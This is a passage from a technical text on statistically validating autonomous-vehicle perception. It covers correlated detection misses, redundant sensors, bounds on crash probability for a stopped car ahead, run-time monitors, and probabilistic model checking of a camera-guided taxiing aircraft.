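The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of safeguards against complacency. Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

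### What a 1% miss rate leaves open

The 10⁻⁴⁰ in the braking example depends on the assumption that misses are independent across frames. Without that assumption, a 1% miss rate is consistent with any probability of 20 consecutive misses from 0 to 1%. The probability is 1% if the detector misses one object in a hundred in every frame and always detects the others, and 0 if a detection follows every miss.

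The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(20 consecutive misses) = P(miss 1) × P(miss 2 | miss 1) × … × P(miss 20 | misses 1 to 19).

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use this formula to describe series of sensor errors. They explain that the later factors are usually larger than the first because an error in one measurement makes an error in the next more likely. A dark object that reflects little laser light, a gust of rain or a low sun can affect a sensor for several seconds. They treat general weather separately because it lasts for minutes or hours and changes the error rate over a whole stretch of driving.

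The simplest model with dependence is a two-state Markov chain, like those in Piazzoni and colleagues' perception error model. Let p be the overall miss rate and r the chance that a miss is followed by another. Then

P(20 consecutive misses) = p × r¹⁹.

Suppose a detector misses an object in p = 1% of frames, and r is the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. If r = 1%, misses are independent and the probability of 20 consecutive misses is 10⁻⁴⁰. It rises to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ with r = 0.5 and 1.4 × 10⁻³ with r = 0.9. The overall miss rate stays at 1% because a series of misses begins less often as r increases. With r = 0.9, a miss follows a detection only about once in a thousand frames, but each series of misses lasts ten frames on average.

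### Objects that are hard to detect throughout

In a Markov chain, the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame, so a sixth miss after five is as likely as a second miss after the first. That is unrealistic if the object itself causes the misses, for example because the detector has never learned to recognise its unusual outline.

A *hidden-cause model* gives each encounter its own miss rate. Suppose that 0.1% of encounters involve an object that the detector misses in 90% of frames, and that misses are independent within each encounter. The probability of 20 consecutive misses is then

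0.001 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

If the overall miss rate is still 1%, the detector misses ordinary objects in about 0.9% of frames, and these objects contribute only about 10⁻⁴¹ to this probability. Difficult objects account for almost all long runs of misses, even though they account for only 9% of misses overall.

| Model, each with a 1% miss rate | Probability of 20 consecutive misses | Average runs to the first such series | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
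|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Markov chain, r = 0.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 52 million | 160 million |
| Markov chain, r = 0.9 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 740 | 2,200 |
| Hidden cause | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,200 | 25,000 |

(Each run here contains 20 frames in which the object is present.)

Dependence between errors in successive frames makes the detector far more dangerous, but it also makes the failure much easier to find. At 30 seconds each, 25,000 runs take about nine days on one machine. A small laboratory can therefore find a failure that seemed to require an impossible amount of computation, provided that its simulator includes the difficult objects.

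The two models also produce different test data. With a Markov chain, the chance of another miss stays the same however long the run of misses has lasted. In the hidden-cause example, it rises from 1% at first to 9% after one miss, 82% after two and 90% after three, because each miss makes it more likely that the object is a difficult one. An engineer who measured only the 9% and put it into a Markov chain would estimate the probability of 20 consecutive misses at about 10⁻²², which is 18 orders of magnitude too low, even though the chain matches both the miss rate and the chance of two misses in a row.

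Berk and colleagues avoid this extrapolation by counting harmful series of errors directly. If three errors in a row are dangerous, the tester records how many such series occur per hour of driving and treats these rare series as approximately independent of one another. This method requires no assumption about how errors within a series depend on one another, but it needs more driving because long series are rarer than single errors.

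Dependence between misses also means that many frames can contain little information. In the Markov chain with r = 0.9, measuring the miss rate to a given precision takes about 19 times as many frames as it would with independent misses. In the hidden-cause model, the number of different objects matters more than the number of frames. A million frames from 500 encounters have only a 39% chance of including a difficult object. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 encounters.

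### What a simulator with independent errors leaves out

Suppose a developer measures the 1% miss rate correctly and builds a simulator that draws a miss with that probability independently in each frame. The simulated detector will have the same per-frame miss rate as the real one. But even if the real detector follows the hidden-cause model, the simulated one will almost certainly never miss 20 frames in a row in 25,000 runs, or in 25 billion.

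Importance sampling cannot correct this error. It may precisely estimate the simulator's failure probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the real detector's failure probability is 10⁻⁴.

Making the miss rate depend on the situation helps only if the model includes the variables that matter. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model, for example, did not include reflections. If a reflection causes ten misses in a row on a real road, the model spreads those misses over all cars with similar recorded properties, so it gives the right average miss rate but does not reproduce the ten consecutive misses.

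A better simulator would draw the hidden cause once, at the start of the run, and keep it fixed. In the example, it would choose a difficult object with probability 0.1% and then apply the 90% miss rate until the encounter ends. These two numbers are hard to measure. Estimating the share of difficult objects to within 10% takes about 100,000 encounters by the 100/p rule, and the tester must be able to tell which objects are difficult.

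Errors can also spread from one module to the next, as they did in Tempe, where a change of classification erased the history used for prediction. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled this spread with a Hawkes process, so that an error at one stage raises the error rate at the next by an amount that fades exponentially over time. They injected faults, such as severe weather, into a simulated perception system and found that their model predicted errors better than the alternatives they tested. The model would suit the erased history in Tempe better than the missing goal, whose effect did not fade with time.

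### Redundant sensors

Engineers often add a second sensor to detect what the first one misses. If the two fail independently, this also greatly reduces the testing needed. Testing the sensors together to show that the probability of both missing an object is at most 10⁻⁸ per encounter would take about 300 million failure-free encounters. If their failures are independent, it is enough to show that each sensor's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, which takes about 30,000 encounters per sensor, or 37,000 with a correction for running two tests.

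With correlated failures, the calculation changes. If each sensor has a small failure probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one sensor fails given that the other has failed, so a correlation of 0.01 means that about one failure in a hundred is shared. At that correlation, each sensor in this example would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, and the test would take 100 times as many encounters.

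In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) applied this reasoning to road deaths in Germany. They estimated that showing directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. They counted only one frame per ten metres driven, because consecutive frames are similar. At their lowest labelling price, the test would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

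With two independent subsystems, the requirement falls by a factor of about 28,700, to 52 million frames. With a correlation of 0.01, it is 37 billion frames. At the same price per frame, the two would cost about €40 million and €29 billion. These figures rest on rough assumptions, including how much safer than humans the system should be, and labelling may well be cheaper now. The large increase caused by a small correlation follows from the formula, whatever the price.

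### How correlated are real errors?

The Wuppertal researchers also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had learned from separate images. Using different network designs made almost no difference.

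In the test with letters, each network was wrong about 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.8% of the letters. At a correlation of 0.71, the formula for two correlated errors gives about 6.5%, so the second network would have corrected only a small part of the first one's mistakes.

Giving networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit was more effective and lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. The researchers also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. Mild pressure improved a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, but strong pressure made the individual networks much worse. In one test, average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, and the correlation was still only slightly below 0.3.

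These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues do not apply the figures directly to combinations such as cameras, radar and lidar. Radar does not need daylight, so there is a physical reason to expect it to share fewer errors with a camera than a second camera would. Still, the correlation would have to be extremely low to preserve the reduction in testing, and this would have to be shown. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation by statistics alone takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the earlier example, the tester would have to show that joint failures occur no more than about once in 100 million encounters, which is what separate testing was supposed to avoid.

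In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five image detectors on stop signs, mainly in simulation but also on some recordings from a real vehicle. Poor light, for instance from fog or a low sun, reduced performance the most, which is a more recent example of a shared cause. All five detectors had been trained on the same public image collection, and in the Wuppertal experiments shared training data was associated with more strongly correlated errors. A shared drop in performance identifies conditions in which it is a poor assumption that detectors fail independently, but it does not show how often they fail on the same frame.

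Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement among five detectors as evidence of uncertainty. This works badly when all five fail together. Their method sets low detection probabilities to zero, so if every detector misses a sign, the measured disagreement is also zero.

Bad weather can also reduce the number of misses that a vehicle can tolerate. In one calculation, a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 mph on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Rain can therefore make long series of misses more likely and shorter ones dangerous. A test that varies the detector and the road surface separately will underestimate the combined risk.

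### From 40 hours to 19 million

Berk and colleagues show how much correlations too small to notice can change the amount of testing needed. In their hypothetical example, three identical sensors take 20 measurements a second, and the system fails when at least two of them make a dangerous error at the same time. The target is at most one such failure in ten million hours.

The Bayesian method starts with a standard probability distribution that represents ignorance of the error rate, and updates it with the test results. To be 95% sure that a single sensor meets the target, a tester needs 19.2 million hours without an error. The 3/p rule gives 30 million hours, and the difference comes from the starting distribution.

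If errors in the three sensors are independent, each sensor is allowed one error every 20 hours, and 40 error-free hours of testing are enough. With a correlation of 0.0001, the required testing can rise to 5,900 hours. If the sensors always fail together, it returns to 19.2 million hours, since the extra sensors add no protection.

The 40-hour figure also depends on how long errors last. In this model, two independent errors cause a system failure only if they fall within the same twentieth of a second. If each error instead lasted a second, or 20 measurements, two errors could overlap when they started up to 19 measurements apart in either direction, which gives 39 offsets instead of one. Redundancy would then protect the system less, with failures about 39 times as frequent, even though the sensors are still independent of one another.

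The Uber vehicle had a human backup as well as several sensors. While it was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. A backup who is inattentive a third of the time can reduce the risk by at most a factor of three, even if the lapses are unrelated to the system's errors. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that rarely fail. A better perception system may therefore have a less attentive operator, so a developer cannot measure the system's and the operator's error rates separately and multiply them.

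## A stopped car ahead: from missed frames to a lost object

A series of missed detections becomes dangerous when it is too long for the tracker and brakes to compensate for. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated this limit for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their detector processes ten lidar frames a second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker drops the vehicle and the car stops braking, and five more misses can make a crash unavoidable. Salay and colleagues used this total of 14 misses to relate the probability of a crash to the detector's per-frame miss rate.

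### Why 14 misses

The last five frames follow from the braking distance. The car travels at up to 40 km/h and brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and at most at 2.86 m/s². From full speed, it starts braking about 35 metres from the stopped vehicle to stop four metres short of it. In the worst case, it loses track of the vehicle at 19.65 metres and accelerates at 3.02 m/s² because the road seems clear. Losing the vehicle for 0.48 seconds is then enough to cause a crash.

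A hand calculation gives the same result. At 19.65 metres, comfortable braking has slowed the car to about 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres.

The threshold would be higher in a car that could brake harder. A limit of 2.86 m/s² is low for emergency braking, and Uber's software in Tempe could use up to 7 m/s². At 7 m/s², the same calculation gives an allowable interruption of about 0.9 seconds, which raises the total from 14 misses to 18.

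The nine frames are a design choice. Keeping lost objects for a long time makes the car brake for things that have gone, but dropping them quickly loses real vehicles. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows that the choice depends on whether misses are independent. In its example, a tracker gives a vehicle a 99.9% probability of existing before a detector with a 5% miss rate misses it three times in a row. The probability then falls to 11% if the tracker treats misses as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for their tendency to persist. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors tested.

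A tracker may also keep an object but lose its position. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) gave seven trackers the same pedestrian detections, recorded from a mobile robot. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place in 45% of cases, and five of the seven did in less than 1%. A stopped car is easier to track through such a gap because it doesn't move.

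The total of 14 also assumes that the car brakes again as soon as the detector finds the stopped vehicle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway simulations in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. If a tracker needs several detections to confirm a returning vehicle, that delay takes up part of the 0.48 seconds, and fewer than 14 misses can cause a crash.

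### The linking expression

*The missing link* presents a template for part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its basic unit is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. Here the scenario is the approach to a stopped vehicle, and the pattern is at least 14 misses, consecutive or not. The probability of a crash is then a product of three factors:

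P(crash) = P(crash | scenario and pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario).

Salay and colleagues set the first factor to 1. This is cautious because some patterns of misses, such as two separate groups of nine, would do no harm. For the third factor, they assume one stopped vehicle every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame at full speed, so about 0.22% of frames fall at the end of such an approach.

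The second factor depends on the detector. A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If each frame is missed independently with probability p, the chance of at least 14 misses is

P(pattern | scenario) ≤ Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This is the *linking expression*, which turns a frame-level miss rate into a bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence.

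Conditions such as rain or crowding can change the miss rate without changing how the car brakes, so the template calculates the bound separately for each condition and weights the results by how common the conditions are. Salay and colleagues used one such condition, crowded scenes, which they defined as more than ten objects within 40 metres. They tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on frames from KITTI with a car ahead:

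| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses at the upper limit | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| The same chance at the measured miss rate | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

(The last row applies the linking expression to the measured rates.)

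The upper limits, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, give about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Multiplying by 0.22% gives the final bound, a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second of driving. This corresponds to one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres. The bound covers only one hazardous pattern, and the study does not specify the risk from any others.

### When the bound holds

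Although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound because their sample is small. With only three misses in 67 frames, the upper limit on the miss rate is more than twice the measured value, and the linking expression magnifies that difference to a factor of about 20,000. Even this limit is too low, because the normal approximation it relies on works badly with three misses. The exact binomial limit is about 15%, which would make the bound for crowded scenes 18 times higher. Labelling a few hundred more crowded frames would probably reduce the bound more than improving the detector.

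The assumption of independence matters more. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss it in every later frame too, so they propose a separate linking expression for such cars. If just one stopped vehicle in a thousand were undetectable, the probability of a crash would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the whole bound.

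At a miss rate of 6.7%, an approach contains 3.7 misses on average. If misses are not independent, the share of approaches with 14 or more could be as high as 3.7/14, or 26%. The linking expression gives a share of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for the same miss rate.

The bound is somewhat loose because it counts scattered misses as well as consecutive ones. With independent misses at 6.7%, the tracker would lose the vehicle in only about one approach in a billion. But this probability rises quickly if misses tend to persist. In a Markov chain with the same miss rate, the probability of 14 consecutive misses reaches the bound of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ once a miss has a 40% chance of being followed by another.

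A miss rate that changes with distance is less of a problem. If misses are independent and their average rate over the approach is correct, a constant rate gives the highest chance of 14 misses. For that average to be correct, the test frames must cover the same distances as a real approach, in the same proportions.

Testing whole approaches avoids the assumption. By the 3/p rule, showing that at most one approach in 10,000 contains a sequence of 14 misses takes 30,000 approaches without one. With a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, that is 15,000 kilometres of driving, which a test fleet can easily cover. The main expense is establishing where the stopped vehicles actually were.

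Salay and colleagues point out that retraining the detector changes only the frame-level miss rates, so the higher-level bounds can be recalculated from them automatically. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the new detector's misses are no more persistent than the old one's.

### Long gaps and frequent misses

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues varied the frequency and duration of misses separately. In their simulation, Baidu's Apollo software followed another vehicle to a red light at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A two-state Markov chain made the vehicle ahead disappear and reappear, with average gaps of up to ten seconds. They ran each combination of settings at least 30 times.

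The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Even at a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

The levelling-off doesn't mean that 75% detection is good enough. If a setting causes a collision in 1% of runs, a set of 30 runs will include no collisions about three times out of four. The experiment could reveal common failures but not the rare ones that determine whether a vehicle is safe.

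Short interruptions can also be dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing the road. In another test, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. When this happened in nearly half of all frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The loss of movement history in Tempe had a similar effect. A vehicle directly ahead is in the way even if the software has no estimate of its speed, but to predict a collision with someone crossing, the software has to estimate where they are going.

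### Mean time between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, connect perception errors to the average driving time between collisions, called the mean time between failures. In its simplest form, their model is

collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation,

and the mean time between failures is the inverse of the result. A situation counts as dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a collision. The full model adds up this product over different kinds of road, speed ranges and types of error.

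They applied the model to misses on German motorways. In drone recordings of traffic, cars spent 19.9% of their time in a dangerous situation, such as closing in on a slower vehicle. Human drivers there have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours. Under the model, a target of one severe accident per million hours allows five severe misses in that time, or one in seven billion frames at ten frames a second.

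The linking expression gives a very different requirement. For the stopped car, a miss rate of 3.8% would meet a target of one crash per million hours, provided that misses are independent. The two calculations cover different roads and crashes, but they differ mainly in how they treat a single miss. Oboril and colleagues count every missed frame in a dangerous situation as a collision, whereas under the linking expression the car can recover from up to 13 misses.

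Oboril and colleagues' own data show why the duration of a miss matters. In 1.4 hours of recordings, PointPillars produced three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each missed frame separately gives an estimate of one collision every 0.4 hours, while counting each miss as a single event gives one every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames produce the same error rate in their model, and they leave duration to later work.

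The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent, although heavy rain could make both more likely.

### Weighting misses by their consequences

Many missed objects are parked cars or distant traffic that the vehicle would never hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore marks a missed object as critical only if it is closer than a safe distance calculated from the vehicles' speeds.

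Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance R and a vehicle travelling at speed v, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(R − 0.3v)),

where 0.3 seconds is the reaction time. At 40 km/h, a stopped car requires 1.9 m/s² at 35 metres, 3.7 at 20 metres and 9.3 at ten. The score for a missed object is the highest value reached while the system misses it. Scores below 2 m/s² count as safe and those from 4 m/s² as critical. Two further metrics measure the speed lost to phantom objects and the steering needed to avoid a collision.

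Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker on two public driving datasets, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. One system, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, missed 3,865 cars at least part of the time in the nuScenes data, 919 of them critically. But the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and road boundaries, and about 90% of the critically missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety.

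The score also does not account for how long an object is missed. In one recording, BEVFusion missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, more than ten times as long as the 14 frames in the stopped-car argument. The miss did not count as critical because the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s².

This gap is also strong evidence that misses in successive frames are not independent. BEVFusion missed about 44% of cars in that dataset, so if misses were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. Some of the 160 frames may contain a detection in the wrong place, because the study counts a detection more than two metres off as a miss.

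### Monitors that watch the detector

A run-time monitor tries to recognise unreliable detection during the drive. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one with fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as poor visibility can be partly true. The monitor learned ten groups of conditions, and a readable rule for each, from street images with recorded weather, lighting and image quality. The detector proved unreliable in two groups, including one of dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and the researchers excluded both from the operational design domain.

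They then apply the stopped-car argument to a camera-based detector in the remaining conditions. With a miss rate of 23%, they get a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, about 2,300 times the original bound. They describe the same thresholds of nine and five misses but leave out the linking expression. They also treat every hazardous miss as a crash, which seems cautious. However, at a 23% miss rate, the linking expression gives a 38% chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, so the detector can endanger the car even if its misses are independent.

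Salvi and colleagues' results for this scenario do not support their conclusion that the monitor improves safety. The monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of the validation images (roughly 11). Its advantage was a false alarm rate of only 3%. A neural network used for comparison caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms in 77% of images.

That monitor checks each image separately, while *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses four consecutive frames spanning 1.5 seconds. For these frames, it takes simple statistics, such as averages and maxima, from the inner layers of a lidar detector and uses them to estimate whether the detector is missing any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle.

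The extra frames helped only a little. TRIM rated a frame with a miss as riskier than a frame without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used single frames. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it raised an alarm in 76% of the frames without a miss. About 15% of the frames in the test data contained a miss, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

A variant of TRIM predicted misses up to 2.5 seconds ahead with only slightly lower accuracy. Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors may partly explain this, since an object missed now is likely to be missed again half a second later. TRIM also cannot identify which object is missing, so the planner could respond only with general caution, such as slowing down. Its developers see it as one of several sources of evidence and do not recommend using it alone.

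### What a detector's test report should contain

A test report should show how long the detector's gaps last, as well as its average accuracy. The *nuScenes* (2019) benchmark already defines two measures for each object: the longest gap in detection and the time until the first detection. An object that the system never tracks counts as missed for its entire duration. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports the longest gap as a share of the time the object is present. This share is less useful for assessing braking, because losing a stopped car for 1.4 seconds is equally dangerous whether the car was in view for five seconds or fifty.

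For the stopped-car scenario, the report should state how many vehicles the detector lost for at least nine consecutive frames and how many for at least 14. It should also give the chance of another miss after one, five and nine misses in a row. If that chance keeps rising, the misses probably have a lasting cause, and the linking expression will underestimate the risk. Measuring this requires labels for every frame. nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so a 1.4-second gap contains only two or three.

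The report should break down the results by distance, weather, lighting and type of object, and give an upper confidence limit for each group. It should also give the number of different vehicles as well as the number of frames.

Finally, the report should include closed-loop results and name the tracker and planner used. Piazzoni and colleagues argue in their 2023 work on perception error models that no perception metric suits every driving style. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) offers a practical format, counting how many times in simulations on 155 routes the car failed to brake when it should have, and how many times it braked hard unnecessarily. A detector can miss many frames without failing this test, as long as the car still brakes when it has to.

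## A camera-guided aircraft on a taxiway: calculating failure without sampling

When a system has few enough states, engineers can calculate its failure probability directly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

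TaxiNet's errors are wrong estimates rather than missed objects, and its estimates are off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The study covers two harmful events: straying more than eight metres from the centreline, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

### The error table

As their perception error model, Păsăreanu and colleagues used tables of how often TaxiNet mistakes one true state for another, which machine-learning developers call confusion matrices and produce routinely. They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into straight, left and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted the results. This is the table for headings:

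| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The table gives the probability of each estimate for a given true state. The controller's rules turn each estimate into a steering command, and a model of the aircraft's motion turns the command into the next true state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

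P(s → s′) = Σ α(s, e), summed over every estimate e whose command takes the aircraft from s to s′,

where α(s, e) is the probability that TaxiNet reports e when the true state is s. These probabilities define a Markov chain whose states are positions and headings.

### Three positions and three moves

The same group's *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the rules for a simpler version with three positions (left, centre and right). When an aircraft pointing straight turns left or right, it moves one position to that side and ends up pointing that way. If it then goes straight, it moves another position in the same direction, and if it turns back, it straightens out without changing position. With perfect perception, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

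To keep the arithmetic short, suppose TaxiNet always gets the position right and misreads headings at the rates in the table. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight.

1. On the first move, TaxiNet reads the heading as left with probability 30.4%. The controller turns right to correct it, which takes the aircraft to the right-hand position, pointing right.
2. The aircraft now needs to turn left, and it does so if TaxiNet reads its heading as right or straight. With probability 10.7%, TaxiNet reads it as left. An aircraft on the right that points left is already on its way back to the centre, so the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of both misreadings is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.25%.
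3. An aircraft that stayed in the centre on the first move can make the same two errors on the second and third. This adds 0.675 × 0.304 × 0.107, or 2.20%, for a total of 5.45%.

The full calculation follows every possibility at once:

| State of the aircraft | Start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | 100% | 67.5% | 45.6% | 30.8% |
| Centre, pointing left or right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.0% |
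| Right, pointing right | 0 | 30.4% | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| Right, pointing straight | 0 | 0 | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| Left, any heading | 0 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Off the taxiway | 0 | 0 | 3.3% | 5.4% |

Nothing in this calculation is random, so it has no sampling error. It would take the same effort if the answer were 10⁻⁴⁰.

### The full model and its guard

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that carries out this calculation for larger models. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM on the version with five positions and three headings. The user writes a formula for the probability to be calculated. Here it is P=? [F (|cte| > 8 m)], the probability that the distance from the centreline (cte, for "cross-track error") ever exceeds eight metres. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop to calculate this for about 30 steps. That many steps is enough because the system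 only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* presents its probabilities as graphs, but they can be recalculated from the code in the extended version. With five positions, the probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway after three moves is about 0.9%. The figure is much higher in the three-position example, largely because the aircraft can leave the taxiway after two wrong moves instead of three. The result therefore depends on how finely the engineer divides the taxiway, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the real aircraft's failure probability. Boeing, whose system was at an early stage, was more interested in the trends than in the exact numbers.

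One such trend was that a run-time guard helped. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain patterns of neuron activity to errors of more than one metre or five degrees. If an image triggers one of the rules, the system discards the reading and takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. About 82% of images passed the check, and TaxiNet was more accurate on those. By the same recalculation, the guard lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

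The study also found that the system would very rarely have to hand over control, but this result is less certain. The model treats repeated images as independent, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6%. If images taken moments apart were always rejected together, the probability would be 18%. If the fail-safe works, more frequent handovers would make the system less useful rather than more dangerous.

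*Assumption Generation* describes a stricter monitor that does not rely on error rates. It allows only sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe whatever its true position. This guarantees safety in the model, but as taxiing continues, the probability that TaxiNet will have produced a forbidden sequence approaches 100%, though more slowly if the network is more accurate.

### Uncertainty in the table

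The percentages in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. In the three-position example, sampling error alone gives the 3.25% a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 3.7%. If a failure required ten misreadings, each with a measured rate of 10.7%, the calculated probability could be too high or too low by a factor of about 3.6.

For the full model, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which calculates a confidence interval for each failure probability from the counts in the table instead of the percentages. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals lay between zero and roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and between zero and roughly 6% for turning too far. The guard narrowed the intervals. This analysis was far slower than PRISM's, and anything beyond the three-move case exceeded a two-hour limit.

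They also left out any transition that never occurred in the data, which is risky when the aim is to find rare failures. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Any failure that depends on this error would have a calculated probability of zero.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* warns that a model fitted directly to perception data may not be conservative enough, so that an unsafe system passes verification. Like that paper, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses confidence intervals instead of single probabilities.

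Even with these precautions, the method can require far less testing than plain Monte Carlo. The number of images it needs depends on how common the individual errors are rather than on how rare the whole failure is. By the 100/p rule, 10,000 images are enough to measure a 1% error rate to within 10% of its value. If a failure takes ten such errors in a row and the errors are independent, the same images can be used to estimate a failure probability near 10⁻²⁰. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10²⁰ runs to estimate it.

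### Bright and dark taxiways

These calculations assume that each estimate is independent of the one before, given the true position and heading. In the three-position example, the aircraft leaves the taxiway after TaxiNet wrongly estimates "left" twice. If every image that causes the second error comes from a situation that also caused the first, the probability of leaving the taxiway by the second move is 10.7% instead of 3.25%.

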